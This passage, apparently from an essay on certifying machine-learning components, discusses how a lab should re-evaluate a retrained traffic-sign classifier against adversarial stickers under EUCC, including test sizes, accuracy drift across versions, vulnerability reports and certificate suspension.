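| Checks of the training data | Check the 4,000 new photographs and every changed label |
| Origin of the base model | Compare its hash with the SBOM |

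The laboratory needs to test both the old stickers and new ones designed for 5.0. Attackers may already have the old stickers, but these were computed for the old weights, so their failure on 5.0 is weak evidence of robustness. Designing new stickers takes most of the time, and a maker trying to save money will want to cut that step first.

The evaluators then have to decide which differences in the results matter. Suppose the stickers worked on none of 150 approaches with version 4.0 and on two of 150 with version 5.0. If the versions were equally robust, two successes would both occur with 5.0 one time in four, so the difference is hardly evidence that the classifier got worse. Version 5.0 still fails, because the requirement allows a rate of 2% and the evaluators can only conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 4%.

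A rule that keeps the certificate valid as long as there is "no significant difference" would favor small tests, because they rarely find one. Version 5.0 should have to meet the original requirement on its own. The evaluators could allow for two successes by filming 313 approaches, but they must fix that number beforehand, because a laboratory that may keep filming until the result looks good will pass some classifiers that should fail.

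Comparing the versions directly can reveal faults that the requirement does not cover. Among the 10,000 test photographs, the evaluators can pick out those where exactly one version reads a speed limit as a higher one. If there are ten and version 5.0 is wrong on nine of them, the maker should look for a cause, such as wrong labels in a new delivery, because chance alone would produce a result at least that bad for version 5.0 only about 1% of the time. If version 5.0 is wrong on six of the ten, no investigation is needed, because chance would produce a result at least that bad 38% of the time.

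The evaluators should compare each version with the first certified one as well as with its predecessor. If each version is allowed to be up to 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall from 99.2% to 97.7% in five years. The number of errors would almost triple without any single retraining breaking the rule. The laboratory also needs test photographs that the maker has never seen, and should replace some of them every year.

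Version 5.0 has no certificate until the certification body issues one, so the maker has to plan the evaluation before the delivery date. The certificate for 4.0 can stay valid, because many cars will still run that version. But the five years EUCC normally allows are too long for a classifier. I would limit the certificate to two years and have the laboratory repeat the sticker design on the unchanged version after one year. The certificate should end earlier if a new attack lowers the score below the certified step, or if a new camera or sign design violates the conditions of use.

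### When somebody finds a vulnerability

Eight months after certification, a researcher might publish a sticker attack that makes version 4.0 misread a 60 sign as 100 on a third of approaches. Under EUCC, the maker has to analyse the vulnerability, including the attack potential needed to exploit it, and report to the certification body. If the attack takes more effort than the certificate covers, the certificate can remain valid. Otherwise the maker has to propose a remedy.

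The certification body can suspend the certificate in the meantime. The 2024 regulation limits a suspension to 42 days, which the national authority can extend to a year in total. Afterwards the body confirms the certificate, withdraws it, or replaces it with one that has a different scope. Forty-two days may be enough to correct a line of code, but the classifier's maker will probably need the extension, because it would have to photograph signs with the new sticker, retrain the model and repeat much of the work in the table above.

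A narrower certificate could exclude stickers and keep the signature check. It would be accurate but of little use to a car manufacturer that bought the classifier because of the sticker claim. I think withdrawing the certificate is a clearer signal in such a case.

Suspending or withdrawing the certificate does not change the cars already on the road. Until version 5.0 arrives, their drivers depend on the map-based speed rule. The supply contract should therefore require the maker to inform car manufacturers directly and set a deadline for a corrected version.

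Manufacturers of products under the Cyber Resilience Act, which excludes the sign classifier, already have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A maker of models could adopt the part of TR-03183 on handling incoming vulnerability reports, but would have to decide what counts as a vulnerability, since every classifier misreads some pictures. A sensible threshold is an error that someone can cause repeatedly on purpose.

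The BSI can also publicly criticize a product. In December 2025, the Cologne Administrative Court rejected a software company's urgent application to stop the BSI from publishing such criticism. According to heise online's *BSI may criticize security concept as "conspicuous"*, companies can block a planned publication in advance only in extremely exceptional cases. This gives the BSI a way to warn users about a model that has no certificate to suspend.
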